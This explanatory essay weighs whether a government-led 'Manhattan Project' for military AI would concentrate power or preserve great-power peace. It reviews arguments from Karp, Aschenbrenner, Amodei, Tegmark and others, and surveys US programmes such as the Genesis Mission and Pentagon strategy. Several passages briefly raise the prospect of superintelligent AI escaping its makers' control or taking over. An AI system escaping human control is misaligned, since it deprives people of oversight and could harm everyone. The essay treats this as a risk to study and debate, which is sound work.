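# Would a Manhattan Project for military AI concentrate power or keep the peace among the great powers?

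## What is being proposed, and what do the terms mean?

A Manhattan Project for AI is a proposed programme in which the United States government, usually with allies, would spend heavily and urgently to build advanced artificial intelligence before its rivals do, and then keep it from them. The name refers to the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska made the best-known call for a military version in *The Technological Republic* in February 2025. Karp is co-founder and chief executive of Palantir, an American company that sells software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, and Zamiska is its head of corporate affairs.

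Karp and Zamiska want the United States and its allies to begin a Manhattan Project for military AI without delay. Its purpose is to "retain exclusive control of the most sophisticated forms of AI for the battlefield" (quoted critically in Hartung, 2025, *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy—They're Bloodthirsty*). They mean targeting systems and swarms of drones and robots, which they expect to become the most powerful weapons of the century.

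"Retain" implies that the United States and its allies already had exclusive control, which was doubtful even then. A month before the book came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a language model called R1. Review of Democracy's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025) says the model's success heightened American fears that China was catching up. R1 was not a weapon, so it does not refute the sentence, but it came from the same kind of research that military software increasingly draws on.

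### From a newspaper essay to a company manifesto

The proposal took shape in stages. Writing in the *New York Times* in July, Karp (2023) rejected calls to halt work on the most advanced AI, predicted that America's adversaries would press on regardless, and called the result "an arms race of a different kind". He wanted the state and the technology industry to collaborate more closely. His model was Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which urged him to look into an atomic weapon and to keep in permanent contact with physicists, but Karp did not yet ask for a new Manhattan Project. He also wanted technical and legal barriers to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. He acknowledged that his company, Palantir, had a stake in the debate, since its software already helped US and allied agencies to select targets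 and plan missions.

OODA Loop's *American tech companies need to help build AI weaponry* reproduces the opening of a *Washington Post* opinion piece from June 2024. It describes the same scene at the first nuclear test, and makes much the same argument about peace, as the adapted book excerpt that the *Free Press*, an online magazine, ran eight months later. There Karp and Zamiska made the call explicit. They wrote that the atomic age was ending, that AI would drive the decisive wars of the future, and that aircraft carriers and fighter jets would become accessories to software. They complained that the Pentagon had requested only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, or 0.2 percent of a proposed defence budget of $886 billion. The excerpt does not include the words about exclusive control.

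The most widely read version of the argument mentions neither a Manhattan Project nor exclusive control. It is Palantir's *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a list of 22 points from the book that the company posted on the social network X in April 2026. It had 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*. The post does include the premises of the proposal: adversaries will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide, hard power will rest on software, American power made a long peace possible, and a new era of deterrence "built on A.I." is about to begin.

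Much of the reaction concerned Palantir's politics, but the political scientist Daniel Drezner disputed a premise. In *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, he denies that the atomic age is ending and argues that even an AI arms race would leave the nuclear one in place. If he is right, AI superiority would have to keep the peace among states that can still destroy one another with nuclear weapons.

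### The original Manhattan Project

The wartime Manhattan Project's sole purpose was to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany could. Serious work began in 1942, and the first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) puts the project's duration at about three and a half years.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time. The American Conservative compares it with Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres that private firms announced in January 2025 with White House backing. Stargate's price is more than ten times the inflation-adjusted cost of the bomb, which implies that the bomb cost less than $50 billion in today's money. But the project took a larger share of the economy than that figure suggests. Levin and Maas calculate that at its peak it took about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product, equivalent to roughly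 $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. The Pentagon request that Karp and Zamiska complain about was less than a fortieth of that annual figure.

The Army ran the Manhattan Project in secret under General Leslie Groves. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, recounts that the Army built whole cities at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years, while a counterintelligence section watched the sites and the workers. Companies and universities did much of the work under contract, but the government owned the plants and the bombs, and no contractor could sell the product or decide who might use it. With AI the situation is nearly the reverse, since private companies develop and own the leading models.

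The Manhattan Project's original motive, the danger of a German bomb, had gone by May 1945, but Klare (2025) points out in *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* that the leaders at Los Alamos chose to speed up anyway. A programme that starts as a race against one rival can evidently continue after that rival is gone.

### Two proposals under one name

Karp and Zamiska are asking for weapons, but others have used the same name for something much larger. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every mental field (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). CSIS summarises the plan as a centralised, state-led effort that would coordinate private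 companies' work.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, had made a related argument that June. In a passage quoted by The Free Press, he forecast that machines "will be smarter than you or I" by the end of the decade. He expected that, for national security reasons, the US government would end up running the effort to build them.

At least one person, Jacob Helberg, belonged to both camps. Responsible Statecraft reported that he advised Palantir while serving on the commission, though he denies that this was a conflict of interest. Officials have since used the name so loosely that it can cover almost any public effort to promote AI. Gibbons notes that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes an Energy Department post with a similar slogan.

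Levin and Maas offered a rough test for what counts as a Manhattan Project for AGI. It would need ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, effectively more than private firms could raise, and it would aim to finish within a few years. They do not require a remote laboratory, and they allow that a government could work by secretly supporting companies. Stargate has made the funding criterion out of date, because private firms now announce sums that once only states could raise. A state programme would still differ in that the government would set the goal and decide who gets the result.

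Many arguments hold for one of the two proposals and fail for the other. The argument from urgency is an example. If the first state to build superintelligence could permanently dominate all the others, a six-month lead might justify almost any sacrifice. But a six-month lead in software for steering drones would probably give a state an advantage for only about six months, until rivals copied the software or found a counter.

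Objections to one kind of project also often don't apply to another. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that Outlook Business quotes, argued that rivals would act to stop a Manhattan Project for superintelligence sooner than accept a lasting imbalance. That is plausible if the project could bring permanent dominance, but much less so if it would produce a better targeting system, which a rival would more naturally answer by building its own. Hartung recalls the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam and other technologies that were supposed to bring easy victory but disappointed. That record is a fair reason for caution about drone swarms, but it gives little guidance on a machine that could outthink the people designing the countermeasures.

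The two kinds of programme overlap because general models can become parts of military systems, so either would produce some of what the other is meant to produce. Karp's 2023 essay, for example, first describes GPT-4, a general language model, working out how to stack nine eggs and a laptop, and then argues that AI weapons are needed.

### The terms

*The project* is the hypothetical state-led, allied programme to build advanced military AI and keep exclusive control of it. *Battlefield AI* is the AI that armed forces now use or are developing for targeting, intelligence, planning, drones and robots. An example is Maven, the American targeting software, which supplied data for many air strikes in the war against Iran, according to DW's *Palantir* (2026).

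*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. A system that outdid the best physicists, programmers and military planners at their own jobs would qualify. In Washington the word can now also mean AI in general, because in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (the executive order's text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). The "Super Intelligence Force" described in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) is therefore a task force on all AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still saying "AI" in December. An official who promises American leadership in super intelligence may mean nothing more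 advanced than today's chatbots.

*Exclusive control* means that one state or alliance has a capability and can stop rivals from getting it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs but not exclusive control, because it could not prevent the Soviet Union from building one. For AI, exclusive control depends heavily on *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, making it an *open-weight* model that anyone could download and run.

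*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would suffer too much (punishment) or would probably fail (denial). Missiles aimed at an attacker's cities threaten punishment, while drones that could sink an invasion fleet offer denial. Karp tends to talk about punishment. Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs* quotes him as saying on a November 2026 earnings call that Palantir's products are "built to avoid war", because an adversary would expect a war to be too painful to start.

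In his 2023 essay, Karp cites the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that violence has to be anticipated to coerce anyone. The wartime analogy fails on this point, because the bomb was a secret and so could deter nobody before August 1945. A programme meant to deter has to show rivals enough to convince them, but not enough for them to copy it.

*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Missile submarines provide it, since an attacker who destroyed every silo and airfield would still face the submarines. Second-strike capability supports *strategic stability*, a situation in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for an advantage. Two countries that cannot find each other's missile submarines are close to strategic stability. Software that could track the submarines would upset that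 stability, even if its owner had no wish to attack.

That last case is also an instance of the *security dilemma*: what one state does to be safer makes others less safe, so that they respond in kind. If Japan bought drone swarms to guard its islands, Chinese planners would have to allow for the chance that the same swarms could raid Chinese ports, and they would probably buy more of their own. The dilemma can also end in *preventive war*, which a state begins now because it expects a rival to be much stronger later. Some German leaders reasoned this way in 1914, when they feared the completion of Russia's rearmament. (A state that believes an attack is only days away and strikes first is doing something different, which strategists call pre-emption.)

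A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position. A state that could disarm every other nuclear power without suffering retaliation would have one, but no state ever has. *Unipolarity* is a much weaker condition, in which one state is far stronger than any other. The usual example is the world after the Soviet collapse in 1991, when the United States had no equal but still could not stop Pakistan or North Korea from testing nuclear weapons.

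### What it means to concentrate power or keep the peace

Whether the project would concentrate power depends on whose power is being compared. Between states, the issue is how far the United States and its allies would pull ahead of China, Russia and every other country. Karp and Zamiska want this kind of concentration.

Among allies, the question is who would hold the model weights and who could switch the systems off. Karp and Zamiska treat the United States and its allies as a single owner, but an ally that contributes engineers and money may end up with access that Washington can withdraw. Britain helped build the atomic bomb, but Congress cut off its access to the results in 1946.

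Within a state, power could become concentrated in a president, a military command or the head of a company. Gibbons compares AI with the American rule that only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, and observes that the chief executives of the leading AI companies also make enormously consequential decisions alone. A state-led project might move such decisions from executives to the president, who already has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons.

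"Keeping the peace" also has two meanings. It can mean fewer wars among the great powers or fewer crises that run out of control, and a period can do well by one standard and badly by the other. The *Washington Post* piece of June 2024 celebrates nearly a century without a great-power war but concedes that the handling of nuclear weapons came close to catastrophe dozens of times. Hartung credits luck as much as design for the outcome. AI that made leaders more reluctant to start wars but gave them less time to think in a crisis would do better by the first standard and worse by the second.

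Concentrated power and stability can go together. Palantir, for example, credits American power with making a long peace possible. Peace can also fail when power is widely spread, as it did among the evenly matched states of Europe in 1914. The project might prevent war between the great powers while giving one government tools that its own courts and legislature could not check. Someone could therefore accept everything Karp says about the long peace and still oppose the project because of who would command it at home.

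## What is the case for a government-led, allied project?

Software executives, a former OpenAI researcher and several security analysts have each argued for part of the project, but none of them sets out the whole case. In its strongest form it has six premises:

1. Someone will build AI weapons, whatever the United States decides. This is an observation about battlefield AI and a forecast about superintelligence.
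2. AI will decide the balance of military power. This is a forecast.
3. Authoritarian rivals will not hold back, even if they promise to. This is a forecast based on their past conduct.
4. The side that leads can deter the rest. This is a forecast based on a disputed reading of history.
5. Only a state can supply the secrecy, energy and legal authority. This mixes observations about law with a forecast about espionage.
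6. Allies add chips, talent and legitimacy. The chips and talent are observations, and the legitimacy is a value judgement.

The conclusion is that the United States and its allies should build the most advanced military AI under government direction and keep it from their rivals. This also requires a value judgement that such power is better held by these governments than by anyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defends that judgement in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He favours democracies because he does not know what the right values are, and democracies can correct their mistakes.

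### Rivals and treaties

In 2023 Karp asserted, without evidence, that America's adversaries would proceed. There is now evidence that China is doing so with battlefield AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, reports that China's armed forces are buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The evidence on superintelligence, if anything, points the other way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build it.

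In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that a treaty restraining both the United States and China would favour whichever side cheated. American courts would enforce the treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. Since China is behind in models and chips, a pause that only its rivals observed would help it catch up. Dodge and Hochberg also think that inspectors would be nearly helpless, because the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. They cite German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as precedents.

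The German precedent is weak evidence that inspectors can't detect cheating, because by Dodge and Hochberg's own account the other powers knew about the violations and lacked the will to act. Their remedy also fits awkwardly with their pessimism about inspection. They want the United States to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and skilled people, and they admit that the present controls leak badly. But a government that could track chips well enough to keep them out of China would also have a fair idea of how many China had, which is one of the first things an inspector would want to know.

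Aschenbrenner argues that "breakout" from an AI arms control agreement would be too easy. This is a better argument because it does not depend on China being unusually dishonest. He writes that nuclear arms control was stable in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building more would have gained little. If a lead of a few months in AI meant dominance, a side could gain that dominance by cheating, and even a government that meant to keep its word would fear being the only one to do so.

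Aschenbrenner's own plan, however, ends in a deal. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for accepting limits on superintelligence. China would then be relying on a promise that nobody could force the United States to keep. If fear of betrayal rules out a treaty between equals, it seems likely to be a problem for a deal between a winner and a loser too. An online critique, *Against Aschenbrenner*, argues that he is too pessimistic about international collaboration and too optimistic that AGI would not lead to nuclear war. The second criticism is a little unfair, since he expects strong incentives for first strikes and accepts that the race might end amid a world war.

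### How much a lead is worth

Karp and Zamiska's version requires only software good enough that no adversary would expect to win, not superintelligence. Since they credit the long peace to American supremacy and not to the bomb alone, they are defending superiority rather than the balance of terror that most people associate with nuclear weapons. Whether superiority deters is contested, and in their excerpt they mostly assume that it does.

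Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve their own successors at an accelerating pace, which he calls an intelligence explosion. He says this would produce billions of automated scientists that could develop a century's worth of military technology in less than ten years.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead would mean in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the technological gap at 20 to 30 years. If AI produces a century of progress in a decade, each year of lead is worth about ten years of ordinary development, so a lead of two or three years would create the same gap.

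The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison has two problems. First, the coalition's advantage came from weapons it had already built and crews it had already trained, whereas a lead in AI begins as a lead in ideas. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. Aschenbrenner allows for this friction but expects automated factories to remove most of it. Second, the coalition's superiority won the war but did not prevent it. Iraq invaded Kuwait and stayed there through months of American threats.

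Proponents also differ on how much superiority they want. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, notes that proponents seldom use the term "decisive strategic advantage". Aschenbrenner comes close to the idea, since he thinks a leader could probably disarm even a nuclear rival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of "robust military superiority", which could also describe the United States' position in 1991.

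Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years, and warns that a lead of two months would leave no margin for safety, because each side would rush ahead for fear of the other. Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but estimates that American models are now "at least several months ahead". That is closer to the two months Aschenbrenner fears than to the two years he recommends. Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to widen the gap. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese labs have kept up through talent, loopholes in the controls and "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

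Anthropic also dislikes the word "race", because there is no finish line at which one side wins for good. This view is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's, but it makes the project more demanding, because the allies would have to defend their lead indefinitely.

In *Racing toward Clarity*, a 2025 essay for the research organisation RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating the development of AGI could make relations among the great powers steadier by making the balance of power between them clearer. Her argument rests on a familiar idea in the study of war, that two states are more likely to fight when both expect to win. Clear evidence of which state is stronger therefore removes one reason to fight.

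Kreps's argument works only if other governments can see and believe the lead. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the essay, doubt that they could. Governments can use satellites to count missiles and aircraft, but they can't count an AI model's abilities, and developers' tests are imprecise. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. A project meant to keep its results from rivals would make this worse because it would be very secret. Faster development might still shorten the dangerous period of doubt, but it would give both sides less time during that period to work out how their capabilities compared.

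### Why a state should run it

*The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, makes the fullest case for government control. Aschenbrenner predicts a government-run effort in 2027 or 2028, and calls this forecast descriptive. He thinks officials will not leave the most powerful weapon in the world to a start-up.

Aschenbrenner does not expect literal nationalisation. The government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing, or the leading labs might "voluntarily" merge in a joint venture. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Neither Congress nor the vice-president knew about the original Manhattan Project, and to avoid repeating that, he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials.

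Aschenbrenner's strongest reason is espionage. He thinks a private company probably cannot protect its model weights against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Protecting them would require strict vetting, constant monitoring, guarded data centres and help from American intelligence agencies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. It also concludes, after a year of research, that a national project would not be easy to secure. If that is right, government control would not guarantee secrecy either.

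Aschenbrenner also wants the government in command because he thinks a company's chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow it. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Competing companies would also have trouble agreeing to slow down at a dangerous moment, while a single project could decide to do so on its own. He admits he is not confident the government would be competent, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

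Energy is a weaker reason for a government-led project. Aschenbrenner estimates that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would need 100 gigawatts, and notes that China built about as much generating capacity in the past decade as the United States has in total. American projects can spend ten years getting permits. A government can shorten that wait by changing the rules, but it can do that for private builders too.

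Karp makes a moral argument for partnership between state and industry. In 2018 Google's employees protested against a Pentagon contract, which the company then declined to renew, and in 2019 Microsoft's staff objected to a contract with the Army. Karp complains that such engineers will write software to place advertisements but not to equip the Marines, although they owe their fortunes to the country that protects them. This value judgement appeals to many Americans. But a debt to one's country is a reason to work for its armed forces, which an engineer can do at a private contractor. It does not imply that the state should run the research or that rivals should never have the results.

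Much of Aschenbrenner's argument also supports measures short of a state-led project. Intelligence agencies can help a private lab guard its weights, and regulators can order a pause. Amodei takes roughly this line in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he proposes a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block dangerous models. He adds that tougher measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

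### The allies and the entente

Few dispute the material value of allies. The most advanced chips depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, so Washington could not carry out the project alone without first rebuilding much of the industry. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) also point to the worldwide pool of talent and the networks of cloud computing and finance behind the leading companies. They want a coalition to assess threats and prepare defences, but they take no position on how near AGI is and set aside plans for military AI, so they support the alliance more than the project. The allies' advantage may also be temporary. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that control over the scarce inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

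Aschenbrenner models the inner alliance on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. He would include Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for chips, and NATO for its industry, and he expects allies to check how America uses its power. The Quebec Agreement is an awkward precedent because Congress stopped sharing nuclear work with Britain in 1946.

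Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), described a similar alliance as an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use the resulting military superiority as a threat, and offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the contest. At best this would produce an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant. Amodei called the plan a "current guess" and saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy or peace by itself.

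Amodei and Aschenbrenner compare offering other countries the benefits of AI to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered them civilian nuclear technology. Dodge and Hochberg see the programme as a warning, because some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. The risk could be greater with AI, because a model that designs drugs may also help to design pathogens.

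By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had grown more worried about the democracies themselves. He still wants them to outclass autocracies militarily and ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, but he puts democracies with advanced AI next on the list. Repression used to need the cooperation of many people, some of whom would refuse, and AI may remove that safeguard. He would therefore allow AI for national defence except where it would make democracies more like their adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" could command a drone army, and he suggests oversight from outside the executive branch.

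Amodei writes that if one country's military owned the most powerful AI and nobody else had anything comparable, other countries would be as helpless as mice at war with humans. He is thinking mainly of a dictatorship, but a successful Manhattan Project for military AI would also fit his description.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes more definite rules for the coalition. Members would share chips, defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression. Each would keep authority over its own affairs, and countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the standards. This is looser than Karp's exclusive control, though it would still deny chips to nonmembers.

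### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the risks of AI, replied to the entente essay in the month it appeared. *The Hopium Wars* (2024) argues that the strategy is flawed regardless of one's ethics or geopolitics, and that machines would be the only winners of a race between the United States and China to build AGI. All six premises depend on the assumption that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it. Tegmark thinks that nobody knows how to control a machine far more intelligent than its makers. If he is right, building one first is no advantage. He proposes that both countries develop powerful tools that they can show to be controllable, and keep deterring each other with nuclear weapons in the meantime.

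Supporters of a lead can answer that it would give the leading country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner agrees that controlling superintelligence is an unsolved problem. He wants the United States to have a lead large enough to "cash in" part of it, perhaps by pausing for six months to check that its systems are safe, because a country with a rival close behind would not dare to pause. He also doubts that governments could agree to stop, since any government that understood the danger would also understand the military advantage.

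This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on the leader using the lead to work on safety. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, since its leaders sped up after Germany was out of the war. The disagreement also depends on how likely a permanent AI dictatorship is compared with a loss of control, and nobody can measure either risk. People who think dictatorship is much likelier will be drawn to the entente, and those who think the opposite will side with Tegmark. Drone software can fail badly or kill the wrong people, but it is not going to escape its owners' control and take over the world, so his objection has little force against a narrower programme for battlefield AI.

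### Who gains, and which premises matter most

Several people making this case would profit if it succeeded. Palantir sells targeting software, Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies, and Aschenbrenner now runs a fund that invests in AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Anthropic has had a $200 million Pentagon contract, and critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition. Karp replies that his company's interests and his country's are "fundamentally aligned", and says that Palantir never did business in Russia. Amodei lists AI companies among the dangers and asks for more scrutiny of them, though he concedes that this is awkward for the head of one to say. Neither reply removes the conflict of interest, since a company and its country can agree about the enemy and still disagree about how much the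 country should pay. Amodei's interests are more mixed than Karp's, because a government takeover would end Anthropic's independence, while tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors.

Some of the premises could be dropped or weakened without much damage to the argument. The premise that someone will build AI weapons is redundant if rivals will not hold back. Rivals need not be certain to race, since a serious chance that they will might justify preparing. The allies' chips would be reason enough to include them even if they added no legitimacy. But the conclusion depends on the claims that AI will strongly affect the military balance, that a lead deters more than it provokes, and that a state has to be in charge.

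It is easier to accept that AI matters to the military balance in the case of battlefield AI, where a useful advantage would be enough, than in the case of superintelligence, where the argument rests on a forecast of explosive progress. The need for state control is easier to accept for superintelligence, because few people would want a company to own a machine that could defeat their armed forces, whereas private companies already build battlefield AI for those forces. Both cases also need the claim about deterrence, at least if the aim is peace. A reader who accepts everything except the need for state control will end up close to Amodei, favouring an alliance, chip controls and a strong regulator, but not a Manhattan Project.

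## How close are existing government programmes to this model?

The United States government mostly buys AI from private companies and tries to put it to military use quickly. It has so far chosen neither a Manhattan Project nor the strong regulator that Amodei proposes, but several of its programmes share features with the wartime project.

Five features of the Manhattan Project can serve as tests for existing programmes: state direction, state ownership of the product, secrecy, top priority for scarce materials and labour, and a single military goal. Ownership and secrecy matter most for exclusive control, because a government can direct a programme vigorously and still end up with a product its rivals can buy.

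| Programme | State direction | State ownership | Secrecy | Top priority | Single military goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Yes | Partly | Mostly open | No | No |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Of use, not development | No | Partly | Inside the Pentagon | Military, but seven projects |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary | No | Partly | No | No, mainly cyber defence |
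| Security memorandum, June 2026 | Of use, not development | Rarely | Partly | No | Security, with many uses |
| Super Intelligence Force and Accord | Coordination only | No | No | No | No |
| Drone and autonomy request, fiscal 2027 | Yes | Of the equipment | Partly | Requested | Military, but many systems |
| China's programmes | Strong but scattered | Mixed | High in the army, low for many models | For chips | No |

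### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls it an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the wartime project, leads the mission. It is building a computing platform on which scientists can train models on federal data and use AI agents to run experiments. Trump asked the department to identify at least 20 problems to work on, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. National security is one of the mission's aims, but the order does not call for a weapon.

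The part of the Genesis Mission closest to wartime work is a classified strand, which Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, places under the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads. Most of the rest is open. The Department of Energy has chosen 278 research teams from 342 institutions, and the teams can pick a commercial model from a menu and start work at once, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The department also releases open-weight models to encourage shared scientific work, although this openness makes it hard to keep the technology from China.

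The Genesis Mission is also short of money. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Darío Gil, the mission's director, said "we are limited by funding" and called the mission a decade-long endeavour. The administration itself proposed a 13 percent cut to the department's Office of Science, even though FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* lists that office among the mission's sources of support.

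Japan became the first foreign partner in June 2026. Under the agreement described in the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026), each country will contribute $100 million a year for five years, if future budgets allow it. Japanese institutes and American laboratories will work together on quantum computing, fusion, biotechnology, materials and particle physics. The partnership is for civil science, and neither government has presented it as a way to develop weapons together.

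### The Pentagon as a customer

The military strategy of January 2026 is much closer to the project in spirit. In it, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven projects (Department of War, 2026). Swarm Forge seeks new ways to fight with and against AI, and Agent Network develops AI agents to help commanders with everything from planning campaigns to striking targets. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons within hours, and GenAI.mil gives commercial models to three million soldiers and civilian staff. The others cover simulation, deterrence and office work. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

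Hegseth's plan shares the Manhattan Project's urgency but not its organisation. He prefers competition among small teams to central planning, and he wants to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private firms are investing. He also wants the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, an ambitious target for a department used to old software. Even if the department meets it, the public and any foreign officer who can open an account could have a model up to a month before the military does, whereas exclusive control would require the military to have it first.

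Hegseth wants contracts that permit "any lawful use" of the models, but he does not ask to own them. His demand for that contract term is at the centre of the department's dispute with Anthropic.

Trump's language went further in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which is close to Karp and Zamiska's aim. But the means are again commercial. Agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and may build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. They must also ensure that no supplier can switch off, degrade or secretly alter a system that American forces depend on. That would protect the government's use of a model, but the supplier could still sell the same model to other customers, such as a bank in Frankfurt.

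Some measures in the memorandum could grow into something closer to the project. Officials are to plan high-security computing facilities, recruit a reserve of outside experts, and help companies vet staff and protect their models from theft and distillation. Much of this is security work that Aschenbrenner would give to a government-run project.

A separate executive order signed in the same week, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with models that are unusually good at hacking. The National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system.

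An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day review period. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that Trump cancelled the signing hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks telephoned to object. The Manhattan Project's contractors at Oak Ridge probably could not have changed a presidential order this way. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two June directives as a turn to a more "custodial" policy. That is a fair description of the direction, but for now the government can inspect only what the companies agree to show it.

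On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models. Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the Pentagon's head of research. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the accord does not seem to be legally binding, and Trump did not say what authority the Force would have. The Force's announced job is to coordinate federal policy and deal with companies and the public, though it could one day become the headquarters of a national project.

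### The drone budget

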